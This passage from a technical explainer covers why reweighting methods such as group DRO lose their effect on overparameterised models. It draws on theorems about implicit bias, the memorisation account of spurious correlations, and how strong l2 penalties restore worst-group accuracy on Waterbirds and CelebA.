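ERM keeps every example's weight at 1/n, and importance weighting uses other fixed values. In group DRO, each example's weight is its group's current weight divided by the number of examples in the group.

The simplest theorem is for linear regression, where the model predicts a number θ·x and the loss is half the squared error. One step of gradient descent with step size η is

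θ ← θ − η · [q₁(t)(θ·x₁ − y₁)x₁ + … + qₙ(t)(θ·xₙ − yₙ)xₙ]

Each update is a sum of multiples of the inputs x₁, …, xₙ. The weights change the multiples, but θ can still move only in directions in the span of the inputs, which is the set of all such sums. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one of the points θ can reach fits all the data. So if the training error goes to zero, θ must converge to that point, whatever the weights were during training.

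For example, take two inputs with three features each, x₁ = (1, 0, 1) with target 1 and x₂ = (0, 1, 1) with target 0. Infinitely many parameter vectors fit both, including (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 1). But gradient descent starting from zero can only reach vectors of the form αx₁ + βx₂ = (α, β, α + β). Fitting the two targets requires 2α + β = 1 and α + 2β = 0, so α = 2/3 and β = −1/3, and the only solution it can reach is (2/3, −1/3, 1/3). Giving the second example 100 times the weight of the first changes the path gradient descent takes, but it still ends at this solution.

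Zhai and colleagues demonstrated the theorem on six images of handwritten digits, five 0s and one 1. They trained a linear model with 784 parameters using ERM, importance weighting and group DRO. The training loss went to zero under all three methods, and the parameters converged to the same point.

They then extended the result to very wide networks. For small changes in its parameters, a network behaves almost like a linear model:

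f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇f(x; θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the starting point and ∇f(x; θ₀) is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. This gradient replaces the input x, so the argument about spans applies again. In a sufficiently wide network trained with squared error, each parameter changes so little that the approximation holds throughout training. Zhai and colleagues proved that the final predictions of a reweighted network and an ERM network then differ by at most a constant times the width to the power −1/4, so making the network 16 times wider halves the bound.

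For linear classifiers with logistic loss, they proved that the direction of θ still converges to the max-margin classifier if the weights settle at positive limits. They also showed that if the weights keep changing but stay above some positive level, and the training loss goes to zero, then the direction of θ, if it converges, converges to the same classifier.

### Do group DRO's weights settle?

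The theorems for wide networks and for logistic loss mostly assume that every weight converges to a positive limit. Zhai and colleagues observed that group DRO's weights settled in the experiments with six images, but they did not prove that group DRO satisfies this assumption.

The update rule gives some idea of when to expect this. Group DRO multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × loss) at every step, where η is now the step size for the weights. If two groups k and j start with equal weights, then at any later point

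weight of k / weight of j = exp(η × the sum of Lₖ − Lⱼ over all steps so far)

The ratio settles at a positive number only if this sum approaches a finite limit. This is plausible for a linear model trained with squared error. If the difference in losses starts at 1 and shrinks by 1% per step, the sum never exceeds 100, and with η = 0.01 the ratio of the weights never exceeds about 2.7. But this isn't a proof, because Zhai and colleagues assume that the weights settle when they argue that the loss shrinks this fast.

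With logistic loss, it is harder to tell whether the weights settle. The training loss of a linear classifier falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, so its sum over training grows without limit, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. The weights can settle only if the group losses become nearly equal. Group DRO helps equalise them by giving more weight to the group with the higher loss, which makes that loss fall faster. In the example with points at −1 and +1, the weights become equal when each point is treated as a group.

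Suppose, however, that a third group consists of one positive example at x = 3. It is far from the boundary, so its loss soon becomes negligible compared with the others. These differences in loss keep adding up, and the group's weight drifts slowly towards zero. This breaks the assumption, but the conclusion still holds here because the point at x = 3 is not a support vector, so the max-margin boundary is the same without it.

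The online algorithm departs from the assumption in another way, because it draws one group at each step and gives examples in all other groups zero weight in that step. The argument for linear regression still works, because it allows any weights as long as the training error goes to zero. The theorems for logistic loss and wide networks do not cover this algorithm directly, although one might expect similar behaviour when the steps are small and the random draws average out.

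### From linear models to real networks

All these theorems describe the limit of unlimited training. With logistic loss, training may not reach that limit even on six images. Zhai and colleagues trained their linear model for 10 million epochs, by which time the loss was so small that the computer rounded it to zero and training stopped. The directions that importance weighting and group DRO had reached still differed from that of ERM by about 0.06, an angle of roughly 3.4 degrees, so the methods had not reached the same classifier. The 1/log t rate also doesn't explain why the weights had so little effect on Byrd and Lipton's networks after only 1,000 epochs, which remains an empirical finding about those networks.

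The assumption about width is more restrictive. The argument about spans works because the inputs never change, and in a wide network that behaves linearly, the gradients also stay close to their initial values ∇f(x; θ₀). But in most networks that people use, training changes the internal features and therefore the gradients. Updates from early and late in training can then lie in different spans, so the early group weights can affect the final network. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that results for very wide networks may not transfer to others. Their theorem also requires fully connected layers, a smooth activation function and random initialisation. Sagawa and colleagues used ResNet50, a convolutional network whose activation function has a kink at zero, and started from pretrained parameters. Group DRO's gain on Waterbirds therefore does not contradict the theorem.

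Soudry and colleagues point out that Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, has a different implicit bias from gradient descent. But Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of weights also faded under Adam, so the fading seems to extend beyond the cases the proofs cover.

The most important gap is that Zhai and colleagues have no theorem for wide networks trained with logistic loss and no regularisation, which is close to the setting where group DRO failed on CelebA and MultiNLI. Logistic loss makes the parameters grow without limit, so the network moves far from its starting point and the linear approximation no longer holds. Zhai and colleagues do have a result for networks with an l2 penalty, which keeps the parameters finite.

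Other work covers part of this gap. According to *Position* (2026), Lyu and Li (2020) extended the max-margin result to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. In their image experiments, the margin kept growing after the networks had fitted the training data. Xu and colleagues proved that when a homogeneous network minimises a weighted logistic loss plus an l2 penalty, its margin approaches the largest possible value as the penalty shrinks to zero, for any fixed positive weights. Their proof applies to the minimiser, which training may not find.

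*Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (Wang, 2026) studies networks that recommend medical treatments, trained with patient weights that depend on how well each patient did. Wang states that if the normalised predictions of an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and no penalty converge, they converge to the simplest function that separates the data, under a measure of complexity that does not involve the patient weights. This is closer to the missing theorem, but it assumes convergence and applies to fixed weights, not to the changing weights that group DRO uses.

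Weights could still matter even under the result of Xu and colleagues. A linear problem has only one max-margin classifier, but a deep network may be able to reach the same margin with several different functions. The weights could influence which of these the network learns, even if they cannot change the margin.

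## Why do networks that fit every example fail on the smallest groups?

Group weights have little effect on where training ends, but this doesn't explain why the final network does badly on small groups. A network that fits every training photograph could still classify new photographs by the bird instead of the background. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) argues that training rarely finds such a network because it would have to memorise more examples than one that relies on the background. Memorising an example means fitting it through details that don't help to classify any other example.

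### Changing the size of the model

The 2019 experiments varied the regularisation of networks of a fixed size, whereas Sagawa and colleagues varied the size. They used importance weighting, which is simpler to analyse than group DRO, and chose the weights so that all four groups counted equally.

For CelebA, they trained a ResNet10, a smaller relative of ResNet50, at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed each photograph through a pretrained ResNet18 with fixed parameters, multiplied its output by a random matrix and set the negative values to zero. They then trained a logistic regression on the results, called random features, varying their number from 1 to 10,000.

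| Dataset | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| | Wide enough to fit every example | 0% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| | Enough features to fit every example | 0% | 42.4% or more |

Average test error, by contrast, was lowest for large models. In the models that fitted every example, the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, had the highest test error.

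Sagawa and colleagues also trained the same models without weighting the examples. Worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds at every model size. Weighting therefore helped small models a great deal but large ones hardly at all.

A large model has enough capacity to do as well as a small one on new examples. The width-1 network misclassified at most 12.4% of any training group, so a wider network could classify new photographs in the same way and memorise the training examples that the width-1 network got wrong. The wider network would then have zero training error and a worst-group test error of about 26%. In the experiments, training produced a different solution.

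### Counting the examples to memorise

Suppose a network classifies birds by the background. It gets 95% of the Waterbirds training set right and must memorise the remaining 240 images. Now suppose it classifies them by the bird itself, and gets a hypothetical 10% of the images wrong because some birds are small, blurred or half hidden. It must then memorise about 480 images. Relying on the background can therefore require less memorisation, even though it is the worse rule for new images of rare groups.

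Sagawa and colleagues made this precise with a linear classifier. Each example has a label y and a spurious attribute a, both either +1 or −1. In the two majority groups a equals y, and in the two minority groups a equals −y. The input has three parts:

- a core feature, equal to y plus random noise with variance σ²_core
- a spurious feature, equal to a plus random noise with variance σ²_spu
- N noise features, which are random numbers with mean zero and variance σ²_noise/N, unrelated to y or a

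The noise features make memorisation possible. Each example's N noise features form a vector whose squared length is about σ²_noise, however large N is. When N is much larger than the number of examples n, the noise vectors of different examples are almost at right angles. Adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the parameters θ therefore changes that example's score and leaves all other scores, including those of new examples, almost unchanged.

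Once the classifier can fit all the data, training leads to the max-margin classifier, with or without weights. Up to scaling, this is the classifier that solves

minimise over θ: ‖θ‖², subject to yᵢ(θ·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters. Finding the largest margin for parameters of a fixed length is equivalent to finding the shortest parameters for a fixed margin. This means that we can compare solutions by their squared length, and memorisation adds to it. Adding α times an example's noise vector to θ changes that example's score by α·σ²_noise and adds α²·σ²_noise to the squared length. Raising yᵢ(θ·xᵢ) by an amount r therefore costs r²/σ²_noise. Because the noise vectors are nearly at right angles, the costs for different examples simply add up.

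To see how the costs compare, suppose that the spurious feature has no noise and the core feature has variance 1. A classifier that ignores the core feature can put a weight of 1 on the spurious feature. Every majority example then has yᵢ(θ·xᵢ) = 1, which is just enough. Every minority example has −1 and needs to rise by 2, which costs 4/σ²_noise. The total is

1 + 4·n_min/σ²_noise

where n_min is the number of minority examples.

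A classifier that ignores the spurious feature can put a weight of 1 on the core feature. Half of all examples then fall short of the required 1, whichever group they belong to. The squared shortfall, counting the other half as zero, averages 0.5 per example, so the total is about

1 + 0.5·n/σ²_noise

Adjusting the weight on the core feature can reduce the 0.5 only to about 0.46. With 10,000 examples, of which 100 are in the minority groups, and σ²_noise = 1, fitting every example requires weights with a squared norm of about 400 if the network relies on the spurious feature and about 4,600 if it relies on the core feature. If 3,000 examples are in the minority groups, relying on the spurious feature requires about 8,400, even with the best choice of weight, while the core feature still requires 4,600. In this simplified case, relying on the spurious feature requires a smaller norm as long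 as the minority groups make up less than about 13% of the data, and in Waterbirds they make up 5%.

Sagawa and colleagues proved general versions of the two totals. Under the conditions of the theorem below and for large enough N, there is with high probability a classifier that ignores the core feature, fits every example with the required margin and satisfies

‖θ‖² ≤ γ₁² + γ₂·n_min/σ²_noise

whereas every such classifier that ignores the spurious feature satisfies

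‖θ‖² ≥ γ₃·n/σ²_noise

Here γ₁, γ₂ and γ₃ are positive constants. The first bound grows with the number of minority examples and the second with the total number of examples. When the minority is a small enough share of the data, the classifier that uses the spurious feature has the smaller norm.

### The theorem

The two bounds apply only to classifiers that ignore one feature completely, but the shortest solution may use both. The full proof therefore covers every classifier that fits the data. It shows that the shortest one can substantially memorise at most one in 200 majority examples, because memorising more would make it longer than the classifier that uses only the spurious feature. The core feature is too noisy to fit the rest of the majority on its own, so the classifier must put a large weight on the spurious feature, which causes errors on new minority examples.

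The theorem has four conditions:

- The minority groups contain at least 100 examples but make up at most 1/2001 of the data.
- The core feature is noisy, with σ²_core ≥ 1.
- The spurious feature is precise, with σ²_spu ≤ 1/(16·log(100·n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority examples.
- The noise vectors are not too long, with σ²_noise ≤ n_maj/360,000.

If N is then large enough, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group test error of at least 2/3 with high probability. This is worse than guessing, because the spurious feature points to the wrong label in the minority groups.

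Without noise features, the classifier cannot memorise. For this case, Sagawa and colleagues set the minority share to 1/2001, the core variance to 1 and the noise in the spurious feature to zero. As the groups grow, the worst-group error of the classifier trained with weights stays below 1/4. For comparison, predicting the label from the sign of the core feature gives an error of 16%. The weights are essential here because the minority is so small.

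These conditions are far more extreme than those in the standard datasets. They require at least 200,000 majority examples. At that size, the spurious feature's two means are 2 apart, and its standard deviation can be at most about 0.06. The minority share in Waterbirds is about 100 times larger than the theorem allows. The theorem therefore proves that memorisation can cause the failure, but not that it does so in Waterbirds or CelebA.

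### Balanced groups and weaker spurious features

The effect also occurs in simulations with less extreme conditions. Sagawa and colleagues generated 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority groups. Each had 100 core features with variance 100 and 100 spurious features with variance 1. They trained weighted logistic regressions on random features of these data, as they had for Waterbirds. Worst-group error was lowest, at 28.5%, for a model too small to fit every example, and levelled off at about 55% for very large models.

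They then changed the data to see what caused the difference:

- When they replaced the spurious features with noise that had no relation to a, the model with the lowest worst-group error was one large enough to fit every example.
- When they made all groups the same size, large models had a lower worst-group error than every small model.
- When they made the spurious features noisier, large models improved. Small models did better than large ones only if the spurious features were at least as informative as the core features.

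The memorisation account predicts all three results. If the groups are equal in size, the spurious attribute matches the label only half the time, so a model that relies on it must memorise the other half of the examples. If the spurious features are noisy, a model that relies on them must also memorise many majority examples. Making the spurious features more precise had little effect on small models because, when trained on weighted examples, they relied mainly on the core features.

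Researchers can also balance the groups in real data by subsampling, which, unlike weighting, reduces the number of examples the network has to memorise.

### When the core feature is accurate but weak

The argument so far assumes that the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. This seems doubtful for photographs, where a clearly visible bird determines the label. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption need not hold, and suggest that a model might avoid an accurate core feature because using it takes larger parameters.

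*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the core feature fully predicts the label, but the spurious feature is five times larger and matches the label in 90% of training examples. Gradient descent learns faster from larger features, so ordinary training first produces a classifier that relies on the spurious one. If the inputs contain no noise features, the classifier can fit the remaining 10%, the minority examples, only by using the core feature, and it then does well on new minority examples. If the inputs do contain noise features, training uses those to fit the minority examples instead, without needing more weight on the core feature.

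Bayat and colleagues also proved a version of this for linear classifiers as the number of examples grows and the l2 penalty shrinks. With noise features, the classifier's prediction for a new example approaches that example's spurious attribute, and without them it approaches the label. The failure therefore doesn't require a noisy core feature, but in both models it does require the opportunity to memorise.

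Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) proved in *Malign Overfitting* that, in a simple setting, any learning rule that fits all the training data, with however small a margin, fails to satisfy certain invariance conditions meant to ensure robustness or fairness. Changing the implicit bias so that training finds a different solution among those that fit the data therefore cannot solve the problem in that setting. An algorithm that leaves some examples unfitted does satisfy the conditions. The result is stronger than that of Sagawa and colleagues, who analysed only the max-margin classifier, but some datasets may still have a good solution that fits every example.

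### Traces of memorisation in image networks

Researchers can easily see which examples a linear model with explicit noise features has memorised, but in a deep network they have to infer this from the effect of removing parts of the network.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trained a ResNet50 on Waterbirds with ERM, then zeroed up to three of its channels, choosing those with the largest gradients for each group. Training accuracy changed by at most 2.15 points in the majority groups and by up to 11.96 points in the minority groups, while test accuracy on the minority groups stayed fairly stable. This fits the idea that the channels stored information about particular training images, since removing a generally useful feature should have lowered test accuracy too.

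However, this network had not fitted its training data. In training, it correctly classified only 47.8% of the images of landbirds on water and 69.6% of the images of waterbirds on land. Many minority images may have been close to the decision boundary, where almost any change to the network can flip a prediction. The largest change in accuracy, 11.96 points, corresponds to 22 of 184 images. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how a network memorises once it has fitted every example.

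*FairDropout* (2025) reports a similar pattern on CelebA. Flipping the network's prediction required removing fewer neurons for minority examples than for other examples, and removing those neurons had a smaller effect on worst-group training accuracy. Both results suggest that the network fits minority examples with a few specialised neurons, but a prediction can also be easy to flip because the network's confidence in it is low.

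### Larger models under ordinary training

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They used ERM to train ResNet, VGG and MobileNet models on images and BERT models on text, varying depth and width, until training accuracy was at or near 100%. Some models were pretrained and others started from random parameters.

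Larger models did not have a higher worst-group error in any of these comparisons. For pretrained models, the error fell steadily with size on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. Going from ResNet18 to ResNet152 reduced it by about 18% on Waterbirds. Size made little difference for pretrained models on CelebA, or for randomly initialised networks on any of the datasets.

The findings differ mainly because Pham and colleagues used ERM, whereas the models that got worse with size in the 2020 experiments used importance weighting. A small model trained with ERM already relies on the spurious attribute, because the majority groups dominate the average loss, so it never has the advantage on small groups that importance-weighted models lose as they grow. The two studies' results agree for unweighted models, which also did badly at every size in the 2020 experiments. When Pham and colleagues repeated the random-feature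 and ResNet10 set-ups with ERM, worst-group error on Waterbirds and on CelebA's hair-colour task settled near 50% for large models.

The range of model sizes also matters. In the 2020 experiments, the harm appeared as models grew from too small to fit the training data to large enough to fit it, and in the simulations the error then levelled off. Pham and colleagues mostly compared models that had all fitted, or nearly fitted, their data, so they would have missed any earlier rise.

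Neither difference explains why larger pretrained models improved. They probably did so because pretraining on more varied images gives a large network better features for recognising birds. In the linear model, this corresponds to a less noisy core feature, so relying on it leaves fewer examples to memorise. Pretraining alone is not enough. The Waterbirds models in the 2020 experiments also used features from a pretrained network, but their extra size came from random combinations of those features, which added capacity to memorise but no new information about the birds.

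The finding that size does not hurt also doesn't show that the models are good. Pham and colleagues list ERM's worst-group accuracy as 39.5% on Waterbirds, 58.4% on CelebA and 67.5% on MultiNLI. They recommend large pretrained models when group labels are unavailable, and group DRO when they are available.

### Spurious correlations in high-dimensional regression

The 2020 theorem compares a classifier that can memorise with one that cannot. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) calculated how much linear regression and a simple overparameterised model rely on a spurious feature when trained with ERM.

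Suppose a model classifies photographs of boats and trucks, and we replace a boat on blue water with an unrelated object. If the model's output still tends to match the original label, the match must come from the background. They define reliance on the spurious feature, here the background, as the covariance between the output for the altered input and the original label.

For linear regression with more examples than input dimensions and no l2 penalty, the expected value of this covariance is zero. With a penalty, it is generally positive. A small example shows why. Suppose that the core and spurious features each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.9 and the label equals the core feature. With unlimited data and an l2 penalty of strength λ, the solution puts this weight on the spurious feature:

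0.9·λ / ((1 + λ)² − 0.81)

This is 0 at λ = 0, about 0.23 at λ = 0.1, about 0.31 at λ = 0.5 and about 0.07 at λ = 10. Splitting the weight between two similar features gives a smaller penalty than putting it all on one. A very large penalty shrinks both weights towards zero.

Bombari and Mondelli proved that, with enough data and under conditions on the core features, the penalty that minimises ordinary test loss lies in the range where the covariance is positive and still rising. Tuning the penalty for average performance therefore produces a model that relies partly on the spurious feature. This is reasonable if new data resemble the training data, because blue backgrounds help to identify boats.

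They then analysed a regression on p random features, where p grows faster than the number of examples n. They proved that its predictions approach those of a linear regression with the penalty

λ̃ = 2μ̃²d/(μ₁²n) + 2dλ/(μ₁²p)

where d is the dimension of the core feature (and of the spurious one), and μ₁ and μ̃ measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the activation function. The first term does not contain λ, so the overparameterised model behaves as if it had an l2 penalty even when λ = 0. In one simulation with λ = 0, a standard activation function gave an effective penalty of about 0.05 and a clearly positive covariance. A nearly linear activation function gave about 0.005 and a covariance close to zero.

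When λ = 0, the effective penalty does not depend on p. Adding more random features to a model that already has many should then barely change its reliance on the spurious feature. This may be why size had no clear effect on the networks that Pham and colleagues trained from random parameters. The comparison is only an analogy, because the theorem concerns regression with squared error and does not cover worst-group accuracy.

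The result is also compatible with the finding that strong l2 penalties help group DRO, even though a moderate penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature here. That reliance arises because the spurious feature is correlated with the core feature in the training loss, and Bombari and Mondelli show that it disappears if the two are uncorrelated. Giving all four Waterbirds groups equal weight removes the correlation between bird and background from the weighted loss, so a penalty should no longer favour the background, but only if the model does not fit every example.

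### Large pretrained models

In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) tested model size and class balancing together. They fine-tuned pretrained models with between 3.4 million and 101 million parameters to completion, without early stopping. They balanced the classes instead of the groups, which does not require group labels but only partly corrects the group imbalance. In CelebA, for example, class balancing raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to about 2.9%.

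With a suitable balancing method, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy. The gains were up to 12 points among models that fitted all their training data and up to 40 points among models that did not. On Waterbirds and CelebA, accuracy kept rising well past the size needed to fit all the training data. On CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and non-toxic online comments, it fell slightly after that point. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, larger models did no better or did worse.

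These results limit the claim that overparameterisation hurts the worst group, but they also include an example of the original problem. When LaBonte and colleagues gave the smaller class more weight on CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell sharply during training. They believe the models overfitted the few, heavily weighted examples of the minority group within that class.

They also repeated the ResNet experiments of Pham and colleagues after balancing the classes. On Waterbirds, balancing made the improvement from larger models much greater. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy at every model size but did not change the trend with size.

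The memorisation account does not apply directly to models that are never trained on the task, since they have no training examples of it to fit. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 such models, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. These models learn from captioned images and classify a photograph by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair". The best of them on both bias tests had a worst-group accuracy of 89.2% on CelebA, compared with 41.1% for the group DRO network trained with default settings in 2019.

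Model size alone did not explain the differences in worst-group accuracy. The rank correlation between the number of parameters and accuracy was 0.68 on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, but 0.48 for the worst group on CelebA and 0.05 for the worst group on UrbanCars, where both the background and a second object are spurious attributes. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger model's worst-group accuracy was lower on average, by 0.56 points on CelebA and 4.22 points on UrbanCars.

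The UrbanCars average is not strong evidence that model size does harm. Of the 26 comparisons, the larger model did better in 12 and worse in 13, and the differences were often large. In one pair, worst-group accuracy fell from 76.8% to 31.2%, and in another it rose from 52.8% to 79.2%. The comparisons also reuse many of the same models, so they are not independent.

The amount of pretraining data was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.41 on UrbanCars. Sarridis and colleagues also credit careful data selection, because models trained on a curated dataset scored 25 points higher than models trained on an unfiltered one of similar size. But curation does not always help. Models trained on MetaCLIP2-2.5B, another curated dataset of that size, averaged 49.7%, compared with 54.1% for those trained on the unfiltered dataset.

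On UrbanCars, additional parameters helped more on images whose background and second object both matched the type of car than on images where both conflicted with it. The correlation between network size and accuracy was 0.52 in the first group and 0.16 in the second. The correlation between the amount of pretraining data and accuracy was almost the same in both groups, at 0.53 and 0.54.

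## What does a strong l2 penalty change?

A strong l2 penalty keeps the network from fitting every training example, because the larger parameters needed would increase the penalty more than they reduce the loss. Some training loss therefore remains, and lowering one group's loss can mean raising another's. ERM and group DRO make this trade-off differently, so they no longer have the same best solution.

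### A model with two inputs

The simplest example has two inputs of length 1 at right angles, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with target 1. A linear model with parameters a and b predicts a for the first input and b for the second. With squared error, weights q₁ and q₂ on the two examples and a penalty of strength μ, training minimises

½q₁(a − 1)² + ½q₂(b − 1)² + ½μ(a² + b²)

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives q₁(a − 1) + μa = 0, so

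a = q₁/(q₁ + μ)

and likewise b = q₂/(q₂ + μ). Without a penalty, both predictions are exactly 1 for any positive weights. With a penalty, each prediction falls short of 1, and the shortfall depends on how large the example's weight is compared with μ.

| Penalty μ | Predictions with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Predictions with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 and 0.990 | 0.998 and 0.998 |
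| 0.1 | 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.83 and 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.08 and 0.01 | 0.05 and 0.05 |

When one group is nine times as large as the other, ERM gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Group DRO leads to equal weights, because the groups differ only in size. With a weak penalty (μ = 0.001), the choice between them hardly matters, since the smaller group's loss is only 0.00005 even under ERM. At μ = 0.1, group DRO lowers that group's loss from 0.125 to 0.014 and raises the larger group's from 0.005 to 0.014. At μ = 10, the penalty is too strong for the model to fit either group.

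The penalty effectively limits the squared length of the parameters. Fitting both targets exactly requires a squared length of 2. At μ = 0.1, the ERM solution has a squared length of 0.9² + 0.5² = 1.06, most of which comes from fitting the larger group. At the same μ, the group DRO solution has a somewhat larger squared length of 1.39.

In this example the two inputs use separate parameters, and both predictions stay positive, so a classifier would get both right. Real groups often share a feature that points to different labels. Suppose a common example has input (1, 0) and a rare one has input (−1, 1), again both with target 1. The first feature is the background, which is misleading for the rare example, and the second is a property that only the rare example has. The common example makes up 95% of the data.

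| Penalty μ | Method | Prediction for the common example | Prediction for the rare example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | ERM | 0.997 | 0.961 |
| | Group DRO | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | ERM | 0.85 | −0.23 |
| | Group DRO | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With the stronger penalty, ERM relies on the background and misclassifies the rare example even in training. Group DRO puts less weight on the background and more on the second feature, and classifies both examples correctly.

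### Shared features and memorised details

Both examples concern only how well the model fits its training data, but the formula q/(q + μ) also suggests why a penalty can narrow the generalisation gap.

Suppose each of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images has a detail that no other image shares, and treat each detail as a feature of length 1 at right angles to all other features. ERM gives each image a weight of about 0.0002. With μ = 0.01, an image's unique detail would by itself bring the prediction only to 0.02, against a target of 1. A feature that all the images share has a combined weight of 1 and would by itself bring the prediction to 0.99. The penalty therefore suppresses memorisation much more than it suppresses features that help with many images.

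The background is also a shared feature, so the penalty does little to stop ERM from using it. Weighting the groups equally removes the correlation between the background and the label, which stops the model from using the background.

However, equal group weights give each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land a weight of about 0.0045. With that weight, an image's unique detail could bring the prediction to 0.31, compared with 0.007 for a landbird on land. The images in the smallest group are thus the easiest to memorise, so one would expect that group to keep the largest generalisation gap even with a strong penalty.

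### When is a penalty too weak to matter?

Zhai and colleagues studied this question for methods that reweight examples during training, including group DRO. They add the penalty (μ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², which measures distance from the starting parameters θ₀ instead of distance from zero. For a linear model with fixed weights, training then converges to

θ = θ₀ + (XQXᵀ + μI)⁻¹XQ(Y − f₀)

Here the columns of X are the inputs, Q is a diagonal matrix of the weights, I is the identity matrix, Y lists the targets and f₀ lists the model's initial predictions. The two-input formula is a special case with θ₀ = 0. The solution contains Q, so the weights generally affect it for any positive μ, though the effect may be tiny.

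Their main theorem limits the effect in wide networks trained with squared error. If the penalised network's training loss eventually stays below ε, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most a constant times

width^(−1/4) + √ε

For a very wide network, only the √ε term remains. The theorem still requires fully connected layers and random initialisation, but it no longer requires the group weights to converge.

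The square root is easiest to explain in a linear model. The penalty pulls θ straight back towards θ₀, so gradient descent can still reach only one point that fits all the data, which is where unpenalised ERM ends up. A model with small training errors must be close to that point. The square root appears because, with squared error, a loss of ε corresponds to errors of about √ε.

In the two-input example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the distance to that point is exactly twice the square root of the unweighted average loss. At μ = 0.001, the average loss is 0.000025 and the distance is 0.01, so the prediction for any input of length 1 is within 0.01 of ERM's. At μ = 0.1, the average loss is 0.065 and the two predictions can differ by up to 0.51.

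Zhai and colleagues also added penalties to their experiment on six images of handwritten digits. With μ = 0.1, the training loss fell almost to zero, and ERM, importance weighting and group DRO produced practically the same parameters. With μ = 10, the loss stayed well above zero and the three methods produced different parameters. In the two-input example, μ = 0.1 was already strong, but a penalty's strength depends on the scale of the inputs. For an input of squared length s, the prediction becomes qs/(qs + μ), so longer inputs are easier to fit.

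For classification with logistic loss, a theorem relates the penalised network to the max-margin classifier of its linear approximation. If the training loss is below ε, the two agree on every input that the max-margin classifier assigns to a class with enough confidence. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the required confidence by only about a third. The theorem also requires the weights to converge to positive limits, and it allows disagreement on inputs near the decision boundary, which could include many from rare groups.

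These theorems show that a weak penalty changes little, but not that a strong one improves worst-group accuracy. Zhai and colleagues note that whether it does may depend on the weights. They say the penalty must be large enough to "significantly lower the training performance". The theorems concern the loss, so this need not mean a large fall in training accuracy. If y times the network's output is 1 for an example, the prediction is correct but the logistic loss is still 0.31. A penalised network can therefore classify almost all its training data correctly while its loss is still far from zero.

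### The results for ResNet50

Sagawa and colleagues raised the l2 coefficient from its default of 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA. The lower value was enough to control overfitting on CelebA but not on Waterbirds.

| Dataset | Method | Average, training | Worst group, training | Average, test | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 97.6% | 35.7% | 95.7% | 21.3% |
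| | Group DRO | 99.1% | 97.5% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| CelebA | ERM | 95.7% | 40.4% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| | Group DRO | 95.0% | 93.4% | 93.5% | 86.7% |

With the strong penalty, ERM's worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 21.3%, from 60.0% with the default penalty. The network no longer fitted the smallest groups even in training, as in the example with the misleading background. On CelebA, the accuracy fell from 41.1% to 37.8%, a difference of six photographs, which could be chance.

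This was not visible in average test accuracy on CelebA, which rose from 94.8% to 95.8% when the penalty increased. A researcher who tuned ERM for average accuracy would therefore have chosen the strong penalty.

The stronger penalty raised group DRO's worst-group test accuracy by 45.6 points on CelebA but only 7.7 points on Waterbirds, where group DRO had already reached 76.9% with the default penalty. With the strong penalty applied to both methods, group DRO beat ERM by 63 points on Waterbirds, but much of that difference arose because the penalty lowered ERM's accuracy. Group DRO with the strong penalty beat ERM with the default penalty by about 25 points.

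The penalty therefore helps only in combination with an objective that gives small groups enough weight, such as group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) write that importance weighting also improves worst-group error in strongly regularised networks. This agrees with Byrd and Lipton's finding that an l2 penalty restores some of the effect of importance weights, while dropout does not.

The penalty also narrowed the generalisation gap, though unevenly. On CelebA, the gap between group DRO's worst-group training and test accuracy fell from 59 points to about 7. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues report that the smallest group still had a gap of 15.4 points. If that group also had the lowest test accuracy, 84.6%, the network must have classified all 56 of its training images correctly. This fits the estimate that the smallest group is the easiest to memorise. Group adjustments try to correct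 for the remaining gap by adding a term for group size to the objective.

Group DRO had a higher average training accuracy than ERM on Waterbirds. This can happen because ERM minimises the average loss plus the penalty, not the error rate. As in the two-input example, the same penalty coefficient may also have allowed group DRO to use larger parameters. Group DRO's average training accuracy was less than one percentage point below the 100% it reached with the default penalty, so training accuracy is a poor guide to whether a penalty is strong enough.

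### Learning rates and batch normalisation

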